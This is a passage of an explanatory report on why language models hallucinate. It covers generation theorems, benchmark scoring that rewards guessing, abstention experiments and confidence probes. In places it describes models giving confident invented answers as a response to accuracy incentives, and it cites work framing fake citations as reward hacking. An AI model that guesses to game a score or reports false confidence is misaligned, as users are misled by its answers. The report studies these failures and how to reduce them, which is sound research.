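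Post-training can remove this constraint. Suppose a model always replies "I don't know" when someone asks for an unfamiliar person's birthday, although real text always gives a date. All of the model's output is above the cutoff and none of the real text is, so δ is one. The bound then falls below zero and no longer rules out a model with no errors.

For this reason, Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here refers to δ, which measures only how closely a model's output matches the distribution of the training text. A model with a large δ can still report its confidence accurately, for example by being right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence.

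Kalai and Vempala likewise warn against concluding from their theorem that hallucination is inevitable. Some evidence suggests that post-training weakens calibration in practice. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right, but the match was weaker afterwards. Kalai and Vempala say this is consistent with their theory, but note that calibration on an exam isn't the same as calibration over generated facts.

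In the theorem's setting, a model can escape the bound by abstaining and lose almost no correct answers. Suppose users ask 1,000 birthday questions, of which 200 concern people absent from the training data. Random guesses would get about 0.5 of those 200 right on average, so a model that abstains on all of them loses about half a correct answer and avoids nearly 200 errors.

Abstaining loses more correct answers when the model's guesses would be more accurate. On 200 unfamiliar yes-or-no questions, it loses about 100. Many real questions fall somewhere in between, because a model often has partial knowledge, such as the decade of someone's birth. The calculation also assumes that the model can identify the people it knows nothing about, and the theorem doesn't establish whether real models can.

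The singleton bound also doesn't explain every well-known kind of hallucination. Chatbots are notorious for inventing references, yet the share of book and article titles seen only once should be low, because authors and publishers advertise their work. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The chatbots' invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation may have the same cause, because a dissertation's title tends to appear on web pages, CVs and library lists. If so, a better model could give the correct title and would not need to abstain.

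### Generating text from an unknown language

A separate group of theorems concerns variety instead of error rates. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) treat learning to write as a game between an adversary and a generator. A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. The adversary secretly picks one language from a collection known to both players and lists its members in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. After each example, the generator has to produce a member that the adversary hasn't listed yet. It gets no feedback on its answers. The generator succeeds if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes.

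A simplified version of one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples uses whole numbers in place of sentences. One candidate language contains all whole numbers, positive and negative. The others contain every whole number from −1 upward, every whole number from −2 upward, and so on without end.

The generator can't work out which language the adversary picked. If the lowest number it has seen is −7, the language could be all whole numbers from −7 upward, all whole numbers from −100 upward, or all whole numbers. E. Mark Gold (1967) and Dana Angluin (1980) showed that for most interesting collections of languages, no method always settles on the right language.

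The generator can still win easily by adding one to the largest number so far, because the result belongs to every candidate that fits the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a generator can always win with any collection of candidates that can be numbered one by one. They assume nothing about probability or about how often words occur together.

Their general method discards candidates that conflict with the examples. It then looks for remaining candidates that are contained in every remaining candidate listed before them, and generates from the narrowest of these found so far. After enough examples, the true language is one of these nested candidates, and any narrower one contains only valid strings. But the method cannot detect when it has reached that point, so it keeps narrowing. Early on, it produces strings that fit the examples but don't belong to the true language, much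 like hallucinations. Later, its outputs are all valid but may come from an ever smaller part of the language, a kind of narrowing that researchers call mode collapse.

### Why a generator cannot have full breadth

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether another method could avoid this narrowing. They consider a generator's range, which is everything it could produce after a given number of examples. A generator has full breadth if its range includes every unseen valid string, and it never hallucinates if its range includes only such strings. They ask whether a generator can meet both conditions from some point on.

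The generator can't do this in the toy game. The adversary lists −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on upward. If this continued forever, the language would be all integers from −1 upward, so the generator's range must eventually be exactly the unlisted numbers above −1. Once it is, the adversary lists −2 and continues upward. The generator now has to allow for the language of all integers from −2 upward, and when its range matches that language, the adversary lists −3.

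By repeating this forever, the adversary lists every whole number, so the true language is "all whole numbers". But the generator keeps leaving infinitely many negative numbers out of its range, so it never settles on full breadth. A generator that never narrows its range avoids this failure, but it hallucinates forever if the true language has a lowest number.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove a general version in which the examples are random instead of chosen by an adversary. It applies to every collection of languages that no method can identify, and to any generator for which a program can determine whether a given string is a possible output. This includes every system that writes one token at a time. They report that Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later found a collection for which no generator of any kind can succeed.

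Slightly weaker demands don't help much. If a generator's range must eventually stop changing, it still fails even when it may leave out any finite number of valid strings. Under the same condition, it also fails when it may include some invalid strings but must keep its range closer to the true language than to any other candidate.

Full breadth is an extreme requirement, however. A generator that writes true statements must be able to produce every true statement, including those its examples give no information about. A chatbot that declines to guess an unfamiliar person's birthday fails this requirement, but few users would call that a loss of capability. The theorem also doesn't measure how much of the language a generator has to give up.

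### How much variety can survive

Kleinberg and Wei (2025) provide such a measure in *Density Measures for Language Generation*. They calculate the fraction of the first N strings of the true language that the generator ever produces, and let N grow without limit. Among the positive whole numbers, for example, the even numbers have density one half and the powers of two have density zero.

By this measure, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original method can end up with a density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei avoid this by constructing a generator whose outputs are all valid after some point and whose density always stays above a fixed positive number. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that the largest such number is one half, answering a question raised in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025). No generator can guarantee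 more, because strings the adversary has already listed don't count as new, and the adversary lists one string for each one that the generator produces.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because density counts everything the generator produces over the whole game. In the toy game, a cautious generator might only use numbers above the lowest one listed so far. It can't produce −50 when the lowest is −7, but it may produce it later, after the adversary has listed −60. Its outputs can therefore cover a good part of the language over time, even though its range is incomplete at every moment.

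A generator with an average density of one half can still leave large gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* also measures breadth within stretches of the language, and proves that for some collections every eventually valid generator must leave arbitrarily long stretches barely covered. Similarly, a chatbot might write well on most subjects but say very little about a few.

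*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) examines whether a generator gains variety if it may keep making errors forever, as long as they make up no more than a set fraction of its outputs. If the candidates form a list, the guarantee doesn't improve, because a generator can already reach the maximum density of one half with only finitely many errors.

For collections too large to list, whether accepting more errors helps depends on the collection. For any error rate above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection that a generator can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. They also construct a collection from which a generator can produce valid strings, but only with a density of zero. No amount of permitted hallucination raises that density, so accepting more errors adds no variety. Both kinds of collection are artificial, so they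 don't indicate which case real language resembles.

### What examples of errors add

The generator in these games receives only valid strings, much as a language model is pretrained only on text that people wrote. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the generator also receives invalid strings labeled as invalid, it can eventually achieve full breadth without hallucinating, for any list of candidate languages.

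The toy game shows why. The generator's initial hypothesis is that the language is "all whole numbers", so its range includes every unseen number. If that hypothesis is right, no one marks a number as invalid, and the generator has full breadth from the start. If the language is "everything from −7 upward", someone will eventually mark a lower number, such as −12, as invalid. From then on, the generator uses only numbers above the lowest valid example. Once −7 has appeared, the generator's range is exactly right.

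Kalavasis and colleagues see this as a theoretical reason to use feedback in post-training. Their result assumes that the feedback is always correct and eventually covers every string, including the invalid ones. Real feedback covers a tiny share of possible outputs and contains mistakes. Some facts, such as birthdays, also follow no pattern, so marking one birthday as wrong does little to reveal the right one and reveals nothing about anyone else's. But feedback can teach a model to abstain on such questions.

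### Errors and variety in trained models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the statistical theory on models they trained. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

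They then fine-tuned two small T5 models and two small GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies. In one run with the smallest T5 model, about 28% of the facts appeared once. To make the model miscalibrated, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each during the last stage of training, and its hallucination rate in freely written biographies fell by roughly 40%.

The model's accuracy on direct prompts, such as the start of a sentence giving someone's birthday, stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly while the hallucination rate stayed high. The method therefore didn't make the model forget what it had learned, but it prevented some further improvement.

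The effect also depended on the type of model. For the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by only 8 to 10%, and repetition late in training increased it.

Miao and Kearns measured hallucination, miscalibration and errors on direct prompts, but not how varied the generated biographies were. Their explanation for the improvement suggests that variety may have fallen. They think repetition makes a model overconfident about a small set of facts, so it writes more about what it has learned well and less about subjects where it would have to guess. They warn that such a model may keep returning to the repeated facts, and compare it to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers strengthened one of its internal features.

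A model that avoids errors by changing the subject is less useful to someone who has asked a specific question. Abstention affects variety differently, since a model can decline to guess a stranger's birthday and still, in a story, invent birthdays that no one will take as fact. OpenAI's 2025 paper makes the same exception for fiction in describing the goals of post-training. The theorems about breadth don't distinguish factual answers from fiction, because they classify every string as valid or invalid regardless of what the user asked for.

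## The view that grading teaches models to guess

Post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know" about facts it never learned, so the limits of pretraining don't explain why finished chatbots still guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The researchers judged all three answers wrong. One real meaning is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots answered "I don't know" or asked for context.

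Their explanation appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. Pretraining produces the errors, and later training fails to remove them because developers judge models by accuracy, which rewards guessing. On this account, hallucination is an unintended result of training objectives and evaluation, "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

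### Why a guess beats a blank

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", guessing never scores lower than abstaining on any question. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where p is 1/365.

Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They assume that there are finitely many plausible responses, that at least one of them earns the point, and that abstaining never does. The model's probabilities of earning the point must then add up to at least one across the responses that aren't abstentions. At least one of these responses therefore has a probability above zero, which gives it a higher expected score than abstaining.

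The proof doesn't depend on how the model works. OpenAI's preprint notes that it also applies to models that search the web, since guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing useful. If two models have the same knowledge and only one admits uncertainty, the one that always guesses will rank higher.

### The threshold rule

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, a model that answers gains one point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is

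p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining still scores zero, so answering is better only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. A model that is 80% sure of an answer would gain an average of 0.6 points by answering at a penalty of 1 and 0.2 points at a penalty of 3, but lose an average of 1 point at a penalty of 9.

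A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. Suppose it awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error. A model should then answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3 points per error. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the two scoring systems are equivalent.

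The hypothetical model from the start of this report shows how the best policy depends on the penalty. Of its 100 answers, it is confident about 50 (46 right), half sure about 20 (10 right) and guessing blindly on 30 (3 right).

| The model answers | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every question | 59 | 18 | −64 | −310 |
| all but the blind guesses | 56 | 42 | 14 | −70 |
| only when confident | 46 | 42 | 34 | 10 |

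The top row has the best score when errors carry no penalty and by far the worst when each one loses 9 points. If the model isn't told the penalty, it has to use one policy for all of them and will do badly under some. OpenAI's preprint calls this an "inherent tradeoff" and concludes that no single model can then be best in general unless it is always correct.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which are test questions that include the scoring for correct answers, errors and abstentions. A model that knows the scoring can choose the point on its tradeoff curve that scores best, although the curve itself doesn't move.

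Exams have long penalized wrong answers. India's JEE entrance exam has done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT, and students knew the rules when they decided whether to guess. Unlike most earlier research on hallucination, the preprint proposes stating the penalty in the prompt and adding it to mainstream benchmarks, including programming tests, instead of creating more specialized hallucination tests.

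### What popular benchmarks reward

To see how common the problem is, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Together these use ten benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know".

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR, Humanity's Last Exam | none |
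| Mathematics | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | none |
| Following instructions | IFEval | none |
| Fixing software | SWE-bench | none |
| Replies to real users' requests | WildBench | partial |

Even WildBench, in which a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10, may score a partly false answer above an honest "I don't know". The grading instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and a 5 or 6 to a "fair" reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

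Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

The survey is small, dates from mid-2025 and covers the benchmarks that got the most attention. Some less prominent ones do reward abstention. For example, HELM's wider collection includes a test of social bias with a question about a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing. The model has to say who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that it can't know.

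According to the preprint, adding another hallucination benchmark may not help much, because a model that abstains still loses points on all the other benchmarks. The preprint contrasts this with chatbots' habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which developers can correct with a single test because dropping the word barely affects any other score.

### The four-model experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it is unclear which version they used.

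The method was a consistency check in which a model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it replies "I don't know". This can catch invented facts because a model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek did when asked for Kalai's birthday.

The researchers first asked the questions without mentioning any scoring rule. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the accuracy and net scores they report.

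| No rubric stated | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check reduced errors by 10 to 32 per hundred questions, but it also reduced correct answers by 3 to 13. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it for all four models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that reducing hallucination often lowers accuracy in this way, and they see the loss of accuracy as a barrier to adopting such methods.

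They then repeated the test with the rubric added to each question, using thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The next table gives scores per hundred questions at the two lowest penalties.

| Rubric stated | Penalty 0, no check | Penalty 0, with check | Penalty 1, no check | Penalty 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
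| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

The check now improved every model's score, at penalties of 3 and 9 as well. At a penalty of zero, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers changed the procedure and had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gain of one or two points there is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from a second attempt, which takes extra computation.

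A penalty of 1 for errors made the check worthwhile even without an open rubric. When the researchers applied that penalty to answers that models had given without a rubric, the check raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 28 and improved the other three models' scores as well. Stating the penalty still helps, because a model can then abstain on one test without losing points on another that rewards guesses. Without a rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions and got 37% right, but it got 46% right when told to guess.

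In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues retested the two OpenAI models compared at the start of this report, and their results differed somewhat from OpenAI's earlier ones. The paper helps to settle whether the newer model abstained mainly on questions it would have missed or knew more than o4-mini.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rubric | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
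| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rubric | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models had to guess, their accuracy was nearly the same, so GPT-5-mini had little more knowledge than the other model. Guessing instead of abstaining gave it about 6 more correct answers and 56 more errors per hundred questions, so it had abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. If it had abstained on the same number of questions at random, it would have lost about 14 correct answers instead of 6.

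### From benchmark scores to trained models

The experiment used finished models, so it shows why a developer might reject a consistency check, but not that accuracy scores made the models guess. OpenAI accepts in its article that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A public benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it has an indirect influence because developers use scores to choose among data sets, designs and training methods. A method that reduces errors but lowers accuracy is then less likely to end up in the released model.

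This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how strong the effect is. Its survey covers public benchmarks and leaves out the rewards that companies use in their own reinforcement learning, which, unlike benchmarks, change the model's weights. Companies can also resist the pressure, since OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it had lower SimpleQA accuracy than o4-mini. Experiments that change the training reward, discussed later in this report, are a more direct test.

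*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of invented answers but don't separate them empirically. A model may invent an answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because its training discouraged abstention. The paper proposes comparing questions about real but obscure things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally poor at retrieving an answer in both cases, but an honest reply would be different.

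### Whether a model can choose to abstain

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection. It argues that a language model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, because it only computes the next token. On this view, incentives can change the style of what the model generates, but it must always generate something.

That is true, but "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training or instructions can make it more likely, whether or not producing it counts as a choice. With the same weights, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of questions without a rubric and on 1.5% when told to guess.

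The critique is stronger where it questions whether models know how likely they are to be right, as the incentive account requires. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, also notes that such a rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that models have this knowledge.

OpenAI's article replies that recognizing the limits of its knowledge can be easier for a model than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence. This is a good answer for complete ignorance, but the example also implies that the estimate becomes harder once a model has partial knowledge.

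### Guessing despite a stated penalty

Another result of the four-model experiment fits poorly with the incentive account. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt included the scoring rules for abstentions and errors. They would have scored higher by abstaining from every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

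With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. At a penalty of 1, stating the rubric raised the net score by 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 13 for GPT-5 and 20 for Grok 4. But at the higher penalties, the models still answered too many questions.

Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but it could have two causes. Suppose a model answers a question when a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3 and its real chance of being right is 60%. It may have estimated the chance at 80% and applied the rule correctly to that bad estimate. Or it may have estimated the chance correctly and answered anyway. More accurate estimates would fix the first problem, while the second calls for training the model to act on the estimates it already makes. A negative score alone doesn't show which problem the model has.

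In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to report their confidence and penalized them between 0.1 and 100 points per error. The models rarely abstained even at the highest penalties, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the threshold rule themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's reported confidence was high enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models listed. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. The reported confidence therefore contained useful information that the models had not used when they answered. All ten scores remained below zero, however, which means the reported confidence was too high. GPT-4.1-mini's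 average confidence was 91%, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 84 percentage points.

Other evidence suggests that models do act on their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They measured each model's confidence in its answer, then asked the questions again with a fifth option to abstain. Models tended to abstain where their confidence had been low, and confidence affected abstention roughly ten times as strongly as the other factors tested.

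To check that confidence was a cause of abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Adding a pattern associated with high confidence made it abstain less, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more. The models also responded to instructions to abstain below a given level of confidence, but not accurately. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of only 10%. It should have answered them all, because even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

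The two studies gave different instructions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to pick an answer, rate their confidence and compare it with a stated threshold. Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also tested 11 frontier models with penalties in their prompts, including a loss of 100 points for a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem. Moon describes the effect on abstention as partial.

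Moon's experiments show how much the wording of the prompt matters. They used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the rubric text from Kalai and colleagues' experiment. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. A model may therefore abstain often without taking the threshold into account.

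Moon also told each model the probability that its answer was correct, so it didn't have to estimate this itself, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. This suggests that they can't apply the rule even when they have the estimate it requires, although some gave their own judgment about as much weight as the stated probability. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold barely changed how often they abstained. These results may not carry over to frontier models, which abstained more at higher thresholds in Kalai and colleagues' experiment.

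A developer can apply the threshold outside the model, so that the model doesn't have to decide when to abstain. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, adjusted the confidence scores using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers that passed the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this kept answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of them were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered only 7% of the questions, so the outside rule scored higher. The rule worked less well when the adjustment came from a different set of questions, because the confidence estimates were then less reliable. With scores adjusted on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it did worse than always abstaining on PopQA, another set of factual questions, at a threshold of 75%.

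## The view that models cannot tell their knowledge from their guesses well enough

An outside rule like Moon's is only as good as the confidence scores it uses. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues argued that these scores may never be good enough. They conjecture that language models lack the information to separate all their right answers from their wrong ones, so a developer who wants almost no hallucinations has to give up many correct answers. If they are right, better incentives wouldn't prevent this loss, because training can't teach a model to act on a distinction it can't make.

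Yona and colleagues cite the theorems by Xu, Kalai, Kalavasis and others, but these theorems don't measure how well a model can identify its own errors. Their case therefore depends on a simulation and experiments with real models.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration alone isn't enough for a model to choose which answers to withhold. Yona and colleagues show this with the example of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but any confidence threshold would make it withhold either all of its answers or none.

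Another model might report 100% confidence in its right answers and 0% in its wrong ones. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it could abstain on every error without losing any correct answers. The two models differ in discrimination, which researchers usually measure by AUROC. This is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The model that always reports 60% has an AUROC of 0.5, and the other has 1.0. The earlier hypothetical model, with its confident answers, half-sure answers and blind guesses, has an AUROC of about 0.89.

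A model can also be badly calibrated and still tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one, its AUROC is 1.0, and a developer can remove all its errors by setting the confidence threshold for answering between the two.

### What weak discrimination costs

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, of which 75% were right. They drew confidence scores for the right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published measurements of language models, and adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71. They then raised the threshold for answering until wrong answers fell from 25% to 5% of all questions. At that threshold, the simulated model discarded 52% of its right answers.

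They also report the capability lost at AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.95, although they describe the simulation only for 0.71. These are the results for 100 questions:

| AUROC | Right answers lost | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any, answering everything | none | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| 0.95 | under 5% | over 71 | 5 | under 24 |

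Other smooth distributions give similar losses. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the losses are 52%, 27% and 7%.

The 5% target is a share of all questions, so the error rate among the answers given is higher. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model gives 41 answers and 5 are wrong, or about one in eight. A developer who wanted 95% of the given answers to be right would have to discard nearly all of them, because under both the simulated distributions and the bell curves, at most about four of the 75 right answers would remain.

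Whether the cut to 5% is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. At 0.71, the cut removes 20 errors but also 39 right answers, so it beats answering everything only if one error does more harm than about two right answers do good. The break-even point falls to about one right answer per error at 0.85, and to less than a fifth of one at 0.95.

AUROC doesn't fully determine how many right answers a model loses when it cuts errors, which is why Yona and colleagues want researchers to publish the whole tradeoff curve. Imagine a signal that identifies 42% of a model's errors with certainty but can't distinguish the rest from right answers. Its AUROC is also 0.71. A model using it could drop 10 or 11 errors without losing any right answers, whereas the simulated model would lose about 11 right answers to do the same. But to get down to 5 errors, the model using this signal would have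 to discard more answers at random, and would keep only 26 right ones, compared with 36 for the simulated model.

### Confidence from repeated answers

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to group those with the same meaning. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, which is

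−Σ p log p

where p is the share of the probability that falls in each group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If they split evenly between two meanings it is 0.69, and if all ten differ it is 2.30.

When the researchers repeatedly asked Llama 2 which country has fado as its national music, it answered Portugal every time. When they asked what the protein STARD10 does, it described a different function each time. The method correctly flagged the second case as a likely hallucination. It also wrongly flagged answers about when a television service launched, because it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

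Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on six open models and five sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true and 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The result hardly changed between models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. They designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and warn that it doesn't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

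Across several studies, Yona and colleagues find AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In one of these studies, by Savage and colleagues, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. In another, by Kang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. The measurements date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced all of these models, so the range may not hold for current ones.

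Combining signals can help. *BEACON* (2026) describes a detector that uses 31 of them, including whether a model's answer stays the same when the question is reworded and whether its chains of reasoning agree. In its best run, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.825 on a benchmark where semantic entropy alone reached 0.595. The improvement is large, but 0.825 is still within the range that Yona and colleagues report. With the two bell curves, cutting errors from 25% to 5% at that AUROC would also remove nearly a third of the right answers.

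### Confidence from a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity might indicate whether an answer is right better than its output does. To test this, researchers use a probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They train the probe on many answers labeled right or wrong, then test it on new ones.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe's performance depends heavily on where in the answer it reads. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most useful position is the word "Hartford". On TriviaQA, a probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.71 when it read the last token of the response and 0.85 when it read the exact answer. The best score from output probabilities was 0.75. For Llama 3 8B, the gain over output probabilities was smaller,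 from 0.79 to 0.83.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained them on each of ten data sets and tested them on the others, where the probes rarely beat a simple measure of output probability. They transferred best between tasks that needed similar skills, such as answering trivia questions and recalling film roles. Yona and colleagues take the generally poor transfer as evidence against a general internal signal of truth.

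*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results. Probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B to detect one of five kinds of truth also worked on the other four. They did poorly when the model told users what they wanted to hear or was instructed to pretend to be dishonest. Those are failures to recognize lies, which is a different problem from recognizing a faulty memory, so the results only partly answer the objection about transfer.

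Some recent detection scores look much better. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports about 0.98 on HaluEval. If models could detect errors in their own answers this well, they could withhold wrong answers while losing almost no correct ones.

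But these scores probably measure something easier. HaluEval supplies the answers, and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so a probe may succeed by learning how invented answers are typically worded. The sampling methods in the first of these papers did poorly, with none scoring above 0.55. This fits the explanation, because sampling measures how unsure a model is about a question, which is the same whether the supplied answer is right or wrong. Servedio and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that earlier research often used unrealistic synthetic data that reveal little about text a model writes itself.

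Even a probe that works may not be detecting anything like self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. In most cases, probes that used a different model's activity on the same question did about as well as probes that used the model's own. In factual tests, the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of questions, so a probe could do well just by recognizing hard questions.

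The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On those questions, a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This suggests that models have some private information about what they can recall, but not much. A developer who only wants to reduce errors can still use a signal of difficulty from any source. But that signal can't identify the hard questions that a particular model happens to get right, so a model that abstains based on it would lose some correct answers.

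### Knowledge that a model doesn't state

Probes can also show that a model has information its answers don't reflect. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models roughly 1,700 questions on subjects such as authors and spouses, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They paired every right answer with every wrong answer to the same question, then calculated how often a given score ranked the right one higher.

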